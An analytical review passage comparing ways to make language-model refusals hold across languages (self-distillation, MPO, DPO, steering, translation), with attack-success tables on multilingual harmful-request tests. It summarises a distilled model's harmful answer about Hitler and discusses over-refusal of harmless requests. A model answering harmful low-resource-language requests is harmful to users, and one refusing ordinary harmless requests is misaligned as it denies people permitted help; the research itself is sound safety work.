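They tested the models on harmful requests in ten languages (the four training languages plus Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese). One test was MultiJail. The other used 500 English requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. GPT-4o translated these requests into the other nine languages. To find requests that were likely to be harmful, the researchers kept only those for which both of the dataset's recorded answers were rated unsafe and at least moderately severe. GPT-5.5 later judged 481 of the 500 harmful, four harmless and 15 ambiguous.

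GPT-4o graded every answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. The paper's attack success rate is the share of answers graded unsafe or invalid, so it is broader than the unsafe rate of Deng and colleagues. The grading instructions don't count a reply in the wrong language as invalid, so GPT-4o could grade an English refusal of a Swahili request as safe.

The table gives the attack success rate averaged over all ten languages. The "teacher" column shows results for the untrained model with the English version and the instruction in its prompt.

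| Model | Test | Untrained | Teacher | After off-policy MSD | After on-policy MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | 20.26% | 5.82% | 10.41% | 5.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 19.70% | 6.84% | 10.98% | 6.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 21.68% | 5.68% | 9.90% | 10.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.08% | 5.12% | 6.54% | 7.62% |
| Llama-2-7B | MultiJail | 22.03% | 0.32% | 8.86% | 2.48% |
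| Llama-2-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 21.88% | 0.40% | 9.96% | 3.90% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MultiJail | 21.21% | 3.75% | 2.92% | 2.03% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 15.82% | 3.60% | 1.22% | 1.78% |

In the teacher column, each model gives far fewer bad answers when the prompt includes the English version of the request. This supports the basic premise that a model's English behavior can be used to improve its weaker languages. After training, the model keeps much of this improvement without needing a translated request.

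On-policy training was much better than off-policy for Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 on both tests. For Qwen3 and Llama 3, the two versions scored within about a point of each other. COPSD lacks this kind of comparison, in which both versions start from the same model and the same privileged context. The results suggest that on-policy training can help in weaker languages too, though not with every model.

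Training a model on XSafety questions doesn't always improve its results on MultiJail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same two collections but took their refusals from an outside teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, and their student models became less safe.

MSD also improved refusals in languages outside its training data. For Llama 3, the average MultiJail failure rate in the six unseen languages fell from 28.9% to 2.5% after on-policy training. The rate also fell in Italian, a high-resource language, from 22.54% to 1.27%. Results for Swahili and Javanese, the two unseen low-resource languages, varied much more between models.

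| MultiJail failure rate | Swahili, untrained | Swahili, on-policy MSD | Javanese, untrained | Javanese, on-policy MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.05% | 33.33% | 15.56% | 3.81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.92% | 67.62% | 19.68% | 16.83% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.06% | 3.17% | 9.52% | 1.27% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.52% | 4.13% | 39.37% | 5.08% |

Qwen3's small improvement in Javanese on MultiJail amounts to nine of the 315 prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its Javanese failure rate fell from 18.0% to 3.2%. Native speakers wrote the Javanese prompts in MultiJail, while GPT-4o wrote those in PKU-SafeRLHF, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

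Qin and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities before and after training. In the four training languages, it fell by 34% for Llama 3 and 39% for Qwen3. It fell nearly as much in the unseen languages, by 30% and 33%, which fits the evidence from Wang and colleagues that a model's languages share much of their refusal mechanism. Most of the divergence remained in both models, yet Llama 3's MultiJail failures fell by more than 90%, so a student apparently doesn't have to copy its teacher closely to learn when to refuse.

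Training models of this size takes little compute. One pass through the questions on a single GPU took 2.1 hours for Llama 3 and 3.0 hours for Qwen3, whose replies were more than three times as long. In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues limited training to 30 minutes and chose the best checkpoint using held-out XSafety questions. Llama 3 still reached 2.69% on MultiJail and Qwen3 10.96%, close to the main results. Unlike COPSD's evaluation, this experiment did not use the test prompts to choose the checkpoint, which makes it useful corroboration.

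### What changed in Qwen's Swahili?

Qwen3 still failed on almost two thirds of the Swahili prompts after training. Most of these failures were unusable answers, as the appendix shows.

| Swahili, MultiJail | All failures before training | All failures after training | Invalid after training | Unsafe after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off-policy | 94.92% | 63.81% | 57.14% | 6.67% |
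| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 94.92% | 67.62% | 60.95% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, off-policy | 99.05% | 53.33% | 39.68% | 13.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 99.05% | 33.33% | 27.62% | 5.71% |

**Qwen3 gave more safe answers in Swahili after MSD,** up from about 5% of the total to 36% with off-policy training and 32% with on-policy training. It is unclear whether harmful answers became less common. They made up 7% of the total after training, but Qin and colleagues give only a combined figure of about 95% for unsafe and invalid answers before training. If 80 of those 95 points were unsafe answers, harm fell sharply, but if only six were, it didn't fall.

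One published example suggests that at least some of the original failures were nonsense. Before MSD, Qwen3 was given a Swahili question about sexual exploitation. It reasoned in English that the user was asking about money for a wedding, then wrote a Swahili reply that repeated the same few words. Qin and colleagues label this reasoning unsafe, but it reads more like a misunderstanding than a willingness to help. After MSD, the model's English reasoning identified the request correctly and considered whether it was illegal or harmful. The Swahili reply was still incoherent, as expected, because the teacher writes Swahili no better than the student.

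If this example is typical, MSD improved both how the model interpreted the request and how it responded. That would be more than one would expect from self-distillation, since the student never sees the English version. Perhaps the model could already interpret much of the Swahili but didn't use that ability well.

According to Qin and colleagues, only the Qwen models have this problem, and only in Swahili. They say that in the other models and languages, most failures are unsafe answers and the number of invalid ones is negligible. If so, Llama 3's improvement in Swahili came mainly from giving fewer harmful answers. Even if their claim is too strong, the failure rates support this reading. Llama 3 failed on 69.52% of the Swahili prompts before training and 4.13% afterwards, so harmful answers must have fallen unless they made up less than 6% of the original failures.

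The contrast between Llama and Qwen also matches the LoDNA results of Oppong and colleagues, who found that harmful Swahili requests moved Llama's activations some way along the English refusal direction but had almost no such effect in Qwen2.5. Llama may therefore already have had a link between Swahili and refusal that MSD could strengthen. But the contrast could also arise because Qwen writes Swahili badly, and these tests can't separate the two explanations.

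### Which part of the teacher's context matters?

Qin and colleagues repeated on-policy training with different information in the teacher's prompt. In one version, the teacher saw a ready-made refusal, as a mathematics teacher might see the solution.

| LLaMA-3-8B | MultiJail failures | PKU-SafeRLHF failures | MMMLU accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.21% | 15.82% | 48.17% | 56.04% |
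| Teacher sees a ready refusal | 11.55% | 12.34% | 18.58% | 30.65% |
| Teacher sees the English question only | 6.98% | 8.70% | 30.31% | 16.00% |
| Teacher sees the instruction only | 8.00% | 10.98% | 34.56% | 38.62% |
| Teacher sees both (full MSD) | 2.03% | 1.78% | 48.16% | 58.11% |

The ready refusal was the least effective at making Llama 3 safer and severely damaged its general ability. Its score on MMMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 48.17% to 18.58%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form as well as losing accuracy. Qin and colleagues suggest that the ready refusal leaked information and taught the student a shortcut, such as refusing without considering the question.

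This explanation is incomplete, because the other partial contexts also hurt performance. When the teacher saw only the English question, it had no refusal to leak, yet Llama 3's score on MGSM, the arithmetic test, fell to 16.00%, even lower than with the ready refusal. Without the instruction, the teacher may have mixed languages or changed the form of its answers, and the student may have learned to do the same. Researchers could check this by examining the language and format of the failed answers.

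Qwen3 didn't suffer the same damage. Its MMMLU score was between 66% and 67.2% with every version of the context, slightly above the untrained model's 64.65%, but the context still affected its safety.

| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail failures | PKU-SafeRLHF failures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.68% | 22.08% |
| Teacher sees a ready refusal | 11.71% | 11.88% |
| Teacher sees the English question only | 15.59% | 17.34% |
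| Teacher sees the instruction only | 11.59% | 10.94% |
| Teacher sees both (full MSD) | 10.04% | 7.62% |

Instructing Qwen3 to reason in English produces most of the gain, even without an English version of the question. If a model can work out what a request means, developers can use questions they have no translation for, but they would lose some safety and, with Llama 3, a good deal of general ability.

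Not all of MSD's effect is transfer from English. After on-policy training, Qwen3's failure rate on the English MultiJail prompts fell from 13.65% to 0.95%. For an English request, the English version gives the teacher no new information, so the improvement must have another source. The instruction to reason before answering may make the teacher more careful in any language. Ichihara and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics, where an unrelated worked example changed the teacher's behaviour enough to help the student. Comparing MSD with a version that gives the teacher an unrelated English question and the same instruction would measure how much the translation itself contributes.

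The results with Chinese as the source language support the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen3 failed on only 6.35% of the Chinese MultiJail prompts, less than half its English rate. Yet Chinese worked slightly less well than English as a source. On-policy training reduced MultiJail failures to 11.79% with Chinese and 10.04% with English, and the off-policy figures were 10.74% and 9.90%. If the model simply passed on the safeguards of its source language, Chinese should have done better. The quality of the model's reasoning in the source language may matter as much as how often it refuses there. Qin and colleagues tested Chinese as a source only with Qwen3, whose training data includes a lot of Chinese, so a language with less text might not work.

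The last of these experiments tested whether the teacher should change during training. Shenfeld and colleagues update their teacher with a moving average of the student's parameters, but doing this in MSD made the model worse.

| Share of the student mixed into the teacher at each update (Qwen3-8B) | MultiJail failures | PKU-SafeRLHF failures | MMMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (frozen teacher) | 10.04% | 7.62% | 66.76% |
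| 1% | 12.03% | 6.70% | 65.59% |
| 2% | 14.67% | 6.74% | 64.62% |
| 5% | 35.49% | 22.24% | 58.46% |

Small updates to the teacher had mixed effects on safety, but with 5% updates the model failed more often on MultiJail than it did before training. This is likely because a student that gets worse also makes the teacher worse, and the teacher then gives it worse guidance. With a frozen teacher, the student's mistakes can't affect the target.

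### General ability, harmless questions and other limits

Full MSD mostly preserved general ability. After on-policy training, the average MMMLU score was within 0.1 points of the original for both Llama models and slightly higher for both Qwen models. The off-policy version lowered Llama 3's MMMLU score by about 1.6 points and Qwen2.5's MGSM score by about 3.5.

Qwen3's arithmetic score rose from 64.87% to 74.04% with on-policy training, but the model probably didn't get better at arithmetic. Before training, it scored 84.4% on the Spanish version of MGSM and only 51.6% on the English version, which has the same problems. Something other than mathematical ability must have lowered the English score, perhaps unfinished answers or the wrong format. English and Chinese together account for about half of the total gain.

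MMMLU and MGSM also can't detect over-refusal, because few exam questions or arithmetic problems look dangerous. A model could refuse every question about household chemicals or medication and still do well on both tests. The appendix to the revised MSD paper mentions tests for this risk that use harmless requests, but it gives no results.

The student may learn to refuse too often. After training, Llama 3 failed on fewer harmful requests than its teacher, 2.03% against 3.75% on MultiJail and 1.78% against 3.60% on PKU-SafeRLHF. A student that only copied its teacher would be unlikely to surpass it on both tests. Reverse KL could have this effect, because it encourages the student to settle on the teacher's most likely behaviour. If the teacher refuses a type of request nine times out of ten, the student may learn to refuse it every time. That helps with harmful requests, but it could also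 turn occasional refusals of harmless requests into regular ones.

*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* reports a related problem in a pilot study. When the teacher was shown a constitution, a set of written principles for safe behaviour, its answers became short and overly cautious, and reverse KL amplified this tendency in the student. MSD gives its teacher a translation and an instruction instead of principles, so the result may not carry over. But MSD also uses reverse KL, so testing it on harmless requests is more important.

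Qin and colleagues name two limits of MSD. The model must already have strong safeguards in the source language and use the extra information in its prompt well. Otherwise, the student may inherit or even amplify the teacher's failures. MSD also depends on accurate translations of the questions. If the English version differs in meaning from the Bengali one, the teacher reasons about a different request from the one the student answers. For example, a translation that removes the harmful part of a request could teach the student to comply with the original.

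XSafety largely avoids translation errors because professionals proofread its questions twice. An inspection of 10% of the questions found more than 99% acceptable. Few low-resource languages have such a collection. The paper's claim that MSD needs no response data is therefore fair, but it leaves out the work of obtaining and translating the questions and the computing time for training. Transfer to unseen languages could reduce that work considerably, since Llama 3 improved in Swahili and Javanese without any training questions in either language.

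## How does self-distillation compare with other ways of making refusals multilingual?

MSD needs translated questions but no example answers. Most rival methods also need answers in every target language, while steering and live translation need no training. In a comparison by Qin and colleagues, who developed MSD, it had the fewest failures on average, and no rival matched it on both safety and general ability. But results from other groups suggest that some rivals can do less damage to a model than they did in this comparison.

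### Training on refusals in every language

*The Language Barrier* (2024) describes the simplest approach, in which developers translate safety training data, combine all the languages into one training set, and fine-tune the model on it. This requires a safe answer to every question in every language.

Preference optimisation also needs an unsafe answer to each question. Its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline.

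In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether DPO has to cover every language. They used language models to generate RefusEU, a dataset with 2,889 training examples in each of 12 European languages. They then trained two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

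| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusal direction removed) | 59.38% | 67.93% |
| All 12 languages | 3.52% | 0.47% |
| English and five other high-resource languages | 3.20% | 2.89% |
| English only | 2.52% | 5.12% |
| All except English | 2.13% | 2.01% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. Their results for the larger model support this, since it still gave harmful answers to 19.80% of the Slovenian requests after English-only training. Their results for the smaller model don't, because English-only training worked better than training on all 12 languages with 12 times as much data. Even in Latvian, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 6.16% of requests after English-only training, compared with 8.07% after training on Latvian alone.

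However, English-only training made the smaller model much worse at replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language is safe, but the user may not understand why the model declined.

Developers may get worse results than these in a new language. Both models had already been through safety training, and removing one direction may leave much of it intact, so DPO may have restored refusals rather than taught them. All 12 languages also have more text than Javanese or Twi.

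### MPO: copying the English preference gap

Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO) is a form of preference optimisation that uses the model's own English behaviour as its target. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who worked on mathematical reasoning, start by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

G = (1/|s|) · ln p(s | x) − (1/|u|) · ln p(u | x).

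Here x is the request, s is the safe answer and u is the unsafe one. Dividing by |s| and |u|, the answers' lengths in tokens, gives an average per token. Unsafe answers are often longer than refusals, which would otherwise distort the comparison.

They measured this gap in Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions in six languages. A failure is an unsafe or irrelevant answer.

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
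|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, G | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Failure rate | 9% | 15% | 22% | 50% | 57% | 55% |

In English, the model gives a typical token of the safe answer about 4.9 times (e^1.58) the probability of a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili, the ratio is 1.05, so the two are almost equally likely.

MPO trains the model to reproduce the English gap in the other languages. For each question, it minimises

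L = (β · G_target − G_English)² + ‖h − h₀‖².

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model and doesn't change during training. β is 1 or 1.5, depending on the model. In the second term, h is the model's activation at the end of the English question and h₀ is the original model's, so this term discourages changes in how the model handles English.

With β at 1, the average gaps in the table would give a first term of (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34 for Swahili and (0.60 − 1.58)² = 0.96 for Arabic. Training therefore pushes harder where the preference is weaker, and the push disappears once the target language matches English. If a gap is already larger than the English one, the formula would shrink it, because squaring penalises a gap that is too large as much as one that is too small. This contradicts the appendix, which claims that training would preserve or even widen such a gap.

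MPO has much in common with self-distillation, since the safe answers in its training data are the model's own English refusals, which Zhao and colleagues translated with Google Translate. The unsafe answers come from PKU-SafeRLHF. But MPO transfers only one number per question from English, while MSD uses the teacher's probabilities at every token. MPO also needs little data. The researchers used 100 questions, each in seven languages, which gave 700 pairs of answers.

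Zhao and colleagues tested MPO on six of MultiJail's languages, where it cut Llama 3.1's average failure rate from 31.91% to 5.98%. DPO reached 14.65% with the same data, and supervised training 22.28%. MPO also reduced Gemma 2's failure rate from 10.95% to 6.77%, but Qwen2.5's only fell from 37.62% to 30.32%. In Swahili, Qwen2.5 still failed on 92.38% of prompts. They attribute this to its weak command of the language, which often leads it to write something unrelated to the request, a problem that also affects self-distillation.

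When the researchers used Bengali as the source language, with its gap as the target instead of the English one, Llama 3.1's failure rate rose to 58.20%, far above the untrained model's. Removing the term that protects English lowered failures slightly, to 4.87%, but the model's average score for multi-turn conversation fell from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10.

### Aligning the questions instead of the answers

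*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the need for answers in low-resource languages. It adds a term called the Multi-Lingual Consistency loss to ordinary safety training in one language. The model processes the same prompt in several languages, and the added term trains it to make the resulting internal representations more nearly collinear, meaning closer to lying along the same line, whatever their lengths.

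If the Swahili and English versions of a request produce similar representations, safety training on the English version should also affect the Swahili one. Developers therefore need translated prompts in each target language but safe answers only in the main language. Bu and colleagues report better multilingual safety across model architectures and training methods, with limited effects on general ability.

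This approach addresses the weak link between languages that Oppong and colleagues found in the LoDNA study. But they also found the link weak for localised prompts, and they caution against relying on translated tests. A consistency loss trained on literal translations might not cover harmful requests that use local expressions. Qin and colleagues did not include this approach in their comparison, so its results can't be ranked against MSD's.

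### Steering and translation at the time of use

Steering leaves the model's parameters alone. In its simplest form, a program adds a multiple of the refusal direction r to the activations at one or more layers while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + α · r.

A larger α pushes the model harder towards refusing. Developers need no example answers to find r.

Wang and colleagues, who developed PolyRefuse, found that adding the English refusal direction sharply reduced compliance in most languages. When Qin and colleagues used PolyRefuse as a baseline, MultiJail failures instead rose slightly, from 21.68% to 23.53% in Qwen3 and from 21.21% to 22.35% in Llama 3. The intervention did affect Llama 3, whose score on the Yoruba version of MMMLU fell from 30.59% to 18.11%. The two studies used different prompts, models and settings, which may explain the conflict, so this baseline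 alone is weak evidence against steering.

Adding the same amount of r to every request also pushes the model towards refusing harmless ones. A program could instead amplify only the movement along r that a request already causes, but this fails if harmful requests cause almost none. In the LoDNA study, harmful requests in several languages caused a small movement the wrong way, which amplification would make worse.

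Translating requests at the time of use relies more directly on the model's English safeguards. A translation system translates each request into English, the model answers in English, and the system translates the answer back. This needs no training, but every request requires two translations, and a mistake in the first can hide the harmful part of a request or make a harmless one look dangerous.

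Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this with EuroLLM-9B, an open model that covers all the languages they tested. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, translation gave more fluent and correct answers in low-resource languages than answering directly, but the 70-billion-parameter models gained little. The test used 50 everyday writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or making a polite request, and did not measure safety.

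The teacher in MSD sees the English version of each request, so its results give some indirect evidence about the safety of translating requests into English. Qwen3 failed on little more than half as many MultiJail prompts with the teacher's context as it did after on-policy MSD without that context. A developer with a good translation system might therefore make Qwen3 safer by translating every request than by training it. For Llama 3, training worked better. The comparison is imperfect because the teacher also saw the original request and an instruction to reason in English. Its English versions were the original test prompts, which native speakers had translated into the other languages, and a machine translation would usually be less accurate.

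### MSD against its rivals

Qin and colleagues trained the supervised and preference methods on the same XSafety questions as MSD, using safe and unsafe answers written by GPT-4o. The table shows the main results. Failures include both unsafe and invalid answers, averaged over ten languages. MMMLU and MGSM scores are average accuracy. rDPO is a version of DPO designed to tolerate errors in the training data.

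| Method | Qwen3: MultiJail failures | Qwen3: MMMLU | Qwen3: MGSM | Llama 3: MultiJail failures | Llama 3: MMMLU | Llama 3: MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.68% | 64.65% | 64.87% | 21.21% | 48.17% | 56.04% |
| Supervised training | 17.08% | 59.22% | 73.42% | 8.48% | 17.65% | 20.84% |
| DPO | 19.53% | 65.15% | 65.35% | 8.44% | 41.53% | 53.13% |
| rDPO | 19.65% | 65.26% | 65.89% | 6.09% | 22.86% | 51.89% |
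| Steering (PolyRefuse) | 23.53% | 64.61% | 64.29% | 22.35% | 44.01% | 55.60% |
| SDRRL | 14.16% | 65.07% | 62.40% | 12.61% | 34.28% | 42.65% |
| MPO | 12.44% | 64.78% | 64.62% | 11.84% | 47.87% | 54.25% |
| Off-policy MSD | 9.90% | 66.88% | 75.53% | 2.92% | 46.57% | 55.89% |
| On-policy MSD | 10.04% | 66.76% | 74.04% | 2.03% | 48.16% | 58.11% |

MPO is the strongest alternative overall. It reduced failures in both models and kept most of their general ability. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the other safety test, its failure rates were 9.08% for Qwen3 and 4.38% for Llama 3, higher than the 7.62% and 1.78% for on-policy MSD.

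**Much of MSD's lead on Llama 3 comes from Swahili,** which was not a training language. The model failed on 53.33% of the Swahili prompts after DPO, compared with 4.13% after on-policy MSD. Without Swahili, the average failure rates would be 3.5% for DPO and 1.8% for MSD. Llama 3 also learned to refuse in most of the other languages with DPO, so MSD's clearest advantage is in extending refusals to a weak language the model wasn't trained on.

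The lead over SDRRL on Qwen3 also depends on which model grades the answers. Qin and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, grade the same PKU-SafeRLHF answers.

| Qwen3 failures on PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRRL | 9.12% | 4.61% | 4.60% |
| MPO | 9.08% | 5.28% | 5.91% |
| Off-policy MSD | 6.54% | 4.81% | 3.90% |
| On-policy MSD | 7.62% | 4.21% | 4.50% |

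In GPT-5.5's scoring, SDRRL did slightly better than off-policy MSD. In GLM-5.2's scoring, on-policy MSD beat SDRRL by only 0.1 points, or about five of 5,000 answers. For Llama 3, rDPO did better than on-policy MSD in GPT-5.5's scoring (1.41% against 1.67%), but it also lowered the model's MMMLU score by 25 points.

### Did the rivals have to lose ability?

Three of the other methods made Llama 3 safer but severely damaged its general ability. SDRRL, for example, reduced MultiJail failures from 21.21% to 12.61%, but it also lowered the model's MMMLU score from 48.17% to 34.28% and its arithmetic score on MGSM from 56.04% to 42.65%. The arithmetic loss was concentrated outside English. The score barely changed in English, from 78.8% to 77.6%, but fell from 38.4% to 9.2% in Bengali, even though Bengali was a training language.

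This is very different from SDRRL's original results, in which comprehension and writing improved in the target languages without harming English. The original version used general instructions for training, whereas XSafety consists of safety questions. A model trained on little besides refusals and warnings may well get worse at other tasks.

After supervised training, Llama 3 scored 17.65% on MMMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on the Spanish arithmetic problems fell from 62.0% to 2.4%. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected format, as with some of the partial versions of MSD.

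Other groups found much smaller losses. In the MPO paper, supervised training lowered Llama 3.1's average score on a multilingual version of MMLU only from 48.54% to 47.90%, and DPO lowered it to 47.73%. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that none of their four main DPO training sets lowered the average on a similar test by more than about 0.3 points. The models differed slightly, but the training settings may matter more. Zhao and colleagues used only 700 pairs of answers, and Qin and colleagues tried learning rates (the size of each training step) up to 20 times as high as Zhao and colleagues' maximum. Larger steps can improve refusals while damaging other abilities, so supervised training and DPO can cause large losses but don't always do so.

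Both papers tested MPO on Qwen2.5, which allows a rough check on whether Qin and colleagues tested it fairly. In the six languages the papers share, MPO reduced MultiJail failures by 19% in its own paper (37.62% to 30.32%) and by 43% in Qin and colleagues' (27.2% to 15.7%). For this model, at least, they don't seem to have used a weak version. The Llama results are less reassuring, because MPO raised Llama 3's Bengali failures from 13.97% to 22.22% in Qin and colleagues' experiment, whereas its own paper reports a fall from 49.52% to 12.38% in Llama 3.1. Qin and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the safe answers instead of using the model's own refusals, so they did not test MPO exactly as designed.

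The Qwen2.5 results also show why failure rates from different papers can't be combined in one ranking. The untrained model failed on 73.02% of the Bengali prompts in one paper and 34.92% in the other, although both used MultiJail and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

### What the $0 leaves out

Qin and colleagues also compare what each method's training answers cost them. The figures are their fees for using GPT-4o.

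| Method | Answers needed for training | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | A safe answer to each question in each language | $650 |
| SDRRL | Translations of the model's own English answers | $450 |
| Preference optimisation, including MPO | A safe and an unsafe answer to each question in each language | $1,200 |
| Steering | None | About $0 |
| MSD | None | $0 |

The table leaves out the translated questions, which all the trained methods need, including MSD. MSD only removes the need for the answers.

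It also leaves out computing time, which is higher for MSD. For Llama 3, one pass through the data took 1.35 hours with DPO and 1.05 hours with supervised training, about half to two thirds of the time MSD needed. But when training was limited to 30 minutes, Llama 3 failed on 11.09% of MultiJail prompts after DPO and 12.28% after supervised training, more than four times the rate after MSD.

The cost of the other methods depends heavily on how developers obtain the answers. SDRRL originally used NLLB, which developers can run themselves. MPO originally used 700 pairs of answers. XSafety has 11,200 questions across the four training languages, so if the $1,200 paid for one pair per question, each pair cost about 11 cents, and 700 pairs would cost about $75.

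Developers can also generate answers with an open model, but the answers may be worse. When Qin and colleagues used Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-4o to write MPO's training answers, Qwen3-8B's failure rate on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 9.08% to 13.04%. That was still well below its 22.08% before MPO training.

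## When does distillation make a model less safe?

Qin and colleagues trained four models on GPT-4o's refusals to XSafety prompts, and three of them became safer on MultiJail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on refusals to the same prompts gave harmful answers more often on MultiJail. Those refusals came from an outside teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, so the study doesn't test self-distillation, but some of the causes it suggests could also apply when a model teaches itself.

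### Learning refusals from o1-mini

Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the developers of SDRRL, first presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. They gave o1-mini about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages and trained the student models on its replies. The students learned only from the text of those replies because OpenAI does not release o1-mini's token probabilities.

The researchers trained the students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction to them:

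W = W₀ + B · A.

W₀ is an original matrix of parameters, and training adjusts only the long, thin matrices B and A. At the rank used here (16), this means training 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. Across a whole model, the number of trained parameters was about 0.5% of the model's total.

GPT-4o then graded each model's answers to the 3,150 MultiJail prompts as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table counts only the unsafe ones.

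| Unsafe rate on MultiJail | All ten languages, before | All ten languages, after | High-resource, before and after | Low-resource, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 2.9%, 16.9% | 7.2%, 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 2.7%, 4.4% | 8.0%, 14.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 8.6%, 9.2% | 20.2%, 20.4% |

The teacher's own unsafe rate was 3.1%, so all three students had a better example to follow than their own behaviour.

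The increase recurred in repeated training runs for two of the models. Gemma ended between 18.8% and 21.6% in five runs, and Qwen3 between 8.2% and 8.9%. The increase did not recur for Llama. Its four runs ended at 13.9%, 11.9%, 11.7% and 12.0%, and their average of 12.4% is slightly below the rate before training. (The paper prints the average as 12.73%, apparently with two digits swapped.) In the last three runs, the share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to between 71% and 72%, but the answers that replaced them were unusable rather than harmful.

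The problem also occurs in larger models and without LoRA. After the same training, the unsafe rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama 2 13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma 3 12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% in Qwen3-14B. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma 2's parameters rather than using LoRA, its unsafe rate still reached 19.8%.

### Boundary answers

o1-mini often did more than decline. Many of its replies were **boundary answers**, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject in some detail. One XSafety prompt asks whether Hitler had some good ideas. o1-mini replied that any supposed benefits of his policies were inseparable from a genocidal ideology. The trained Gemma adopted the same measured tone, then listed ideas of his that had appealed to Germans, with antisemitism as one of the items. It had learned the form of the answer better than the judgement behind it.

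Zhang and colleagues used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to sort all 28,190 replies. It classed 57.2% as plain refusals and 33.1% as boundary answers. The remaining 9.7% were neither, including any replies that complied with a harmful request or made no sense. The researchers then retrained the students on the plain refusals alone. They also tested the models on GSM8K, the English set of school arithmetic problems that MGSM comes from.

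| | Before training | All of o1-mini's replies | Plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unsafe rate | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, unsafe rate | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |
| Gemma 2 2B, unsafe rate | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K accuracy | 70.43% | 62.62% | 61.49% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K accuracy | 92.12% | 87.49% | 87.72% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K accuracy | 60.58% | 52.99% | 55.34% |

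Llama 3 and Qwen3 became safer than they had been before any training. Gemma improved too, but its unsafe rate was still more than twice its original rate. None of the models recovered much of the arithmetic ability it had lost.

The repair is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, but it doesn't show that boundary answers in particular are the cause. It removed 43% of the training examples, including the group that should have contained any harmful replies from o1-mini. Dropping the same number of examples at random would show how much of the improvement comes from training on less data, and dropping only o1-mini's harmful replies would show how much comes from removing them.

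Zhang and colleagues suggest three explanations: boundary answers blur the line between acceptable and harmful, the students magnify the teacher's occasional failures, and narrow training makes a model forget what it learned earlier, including its safety training. Only the first has had anything close to a direct test. The evidence for the second is o1-mini's 3.1% unsafe rate and studies of other kinds of bias, and the repair can't be used to distinguish it from the first.

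The researchers consider forgetting the most important cause and cite the lower arithmetic scores as evidence. But in Llama 3 and Qwen3, plain refusals reversed the safety loss while arithmetic stayed about as bad. If the same forgetting had caused both losses, both would probably have persisted. Forgetting is still a plausible explanation for the part of Gemma's safety loss that plain refusals didn't fix.

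### The same prompts, opposite results

The supervised baseline of Qin and colleagues, which made both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B safer, differed from the o1-mini experiment in several ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Qin and colleagues, supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | o1-mini's ordinary replies | GPT-4o's replies, with instructions to refuse unsafe requests politely and explain why |
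| Training languages | Ten | Four |
| Parameters trained | Small added matrices (LoRA) | All |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | Chosen from five values, 0.0000005 to 0.00002 |
| Answers counted as failures | Unsafe | Unsafe or invalid |

Counting invalid answers as failures can reverse a result. In the Llama 3 run in Zhang and colleagues' main table, unsafe answers rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, but safe answers also rose, from 77.3% to 79.2%. If invalid answers counted as failures, the failure rate in that run would have fallen from 22.7% to 20.8%, but in the other three runs it would have risen to between 28% and 29%. The counting rule therefore explains the conflict in only one of the four runs.

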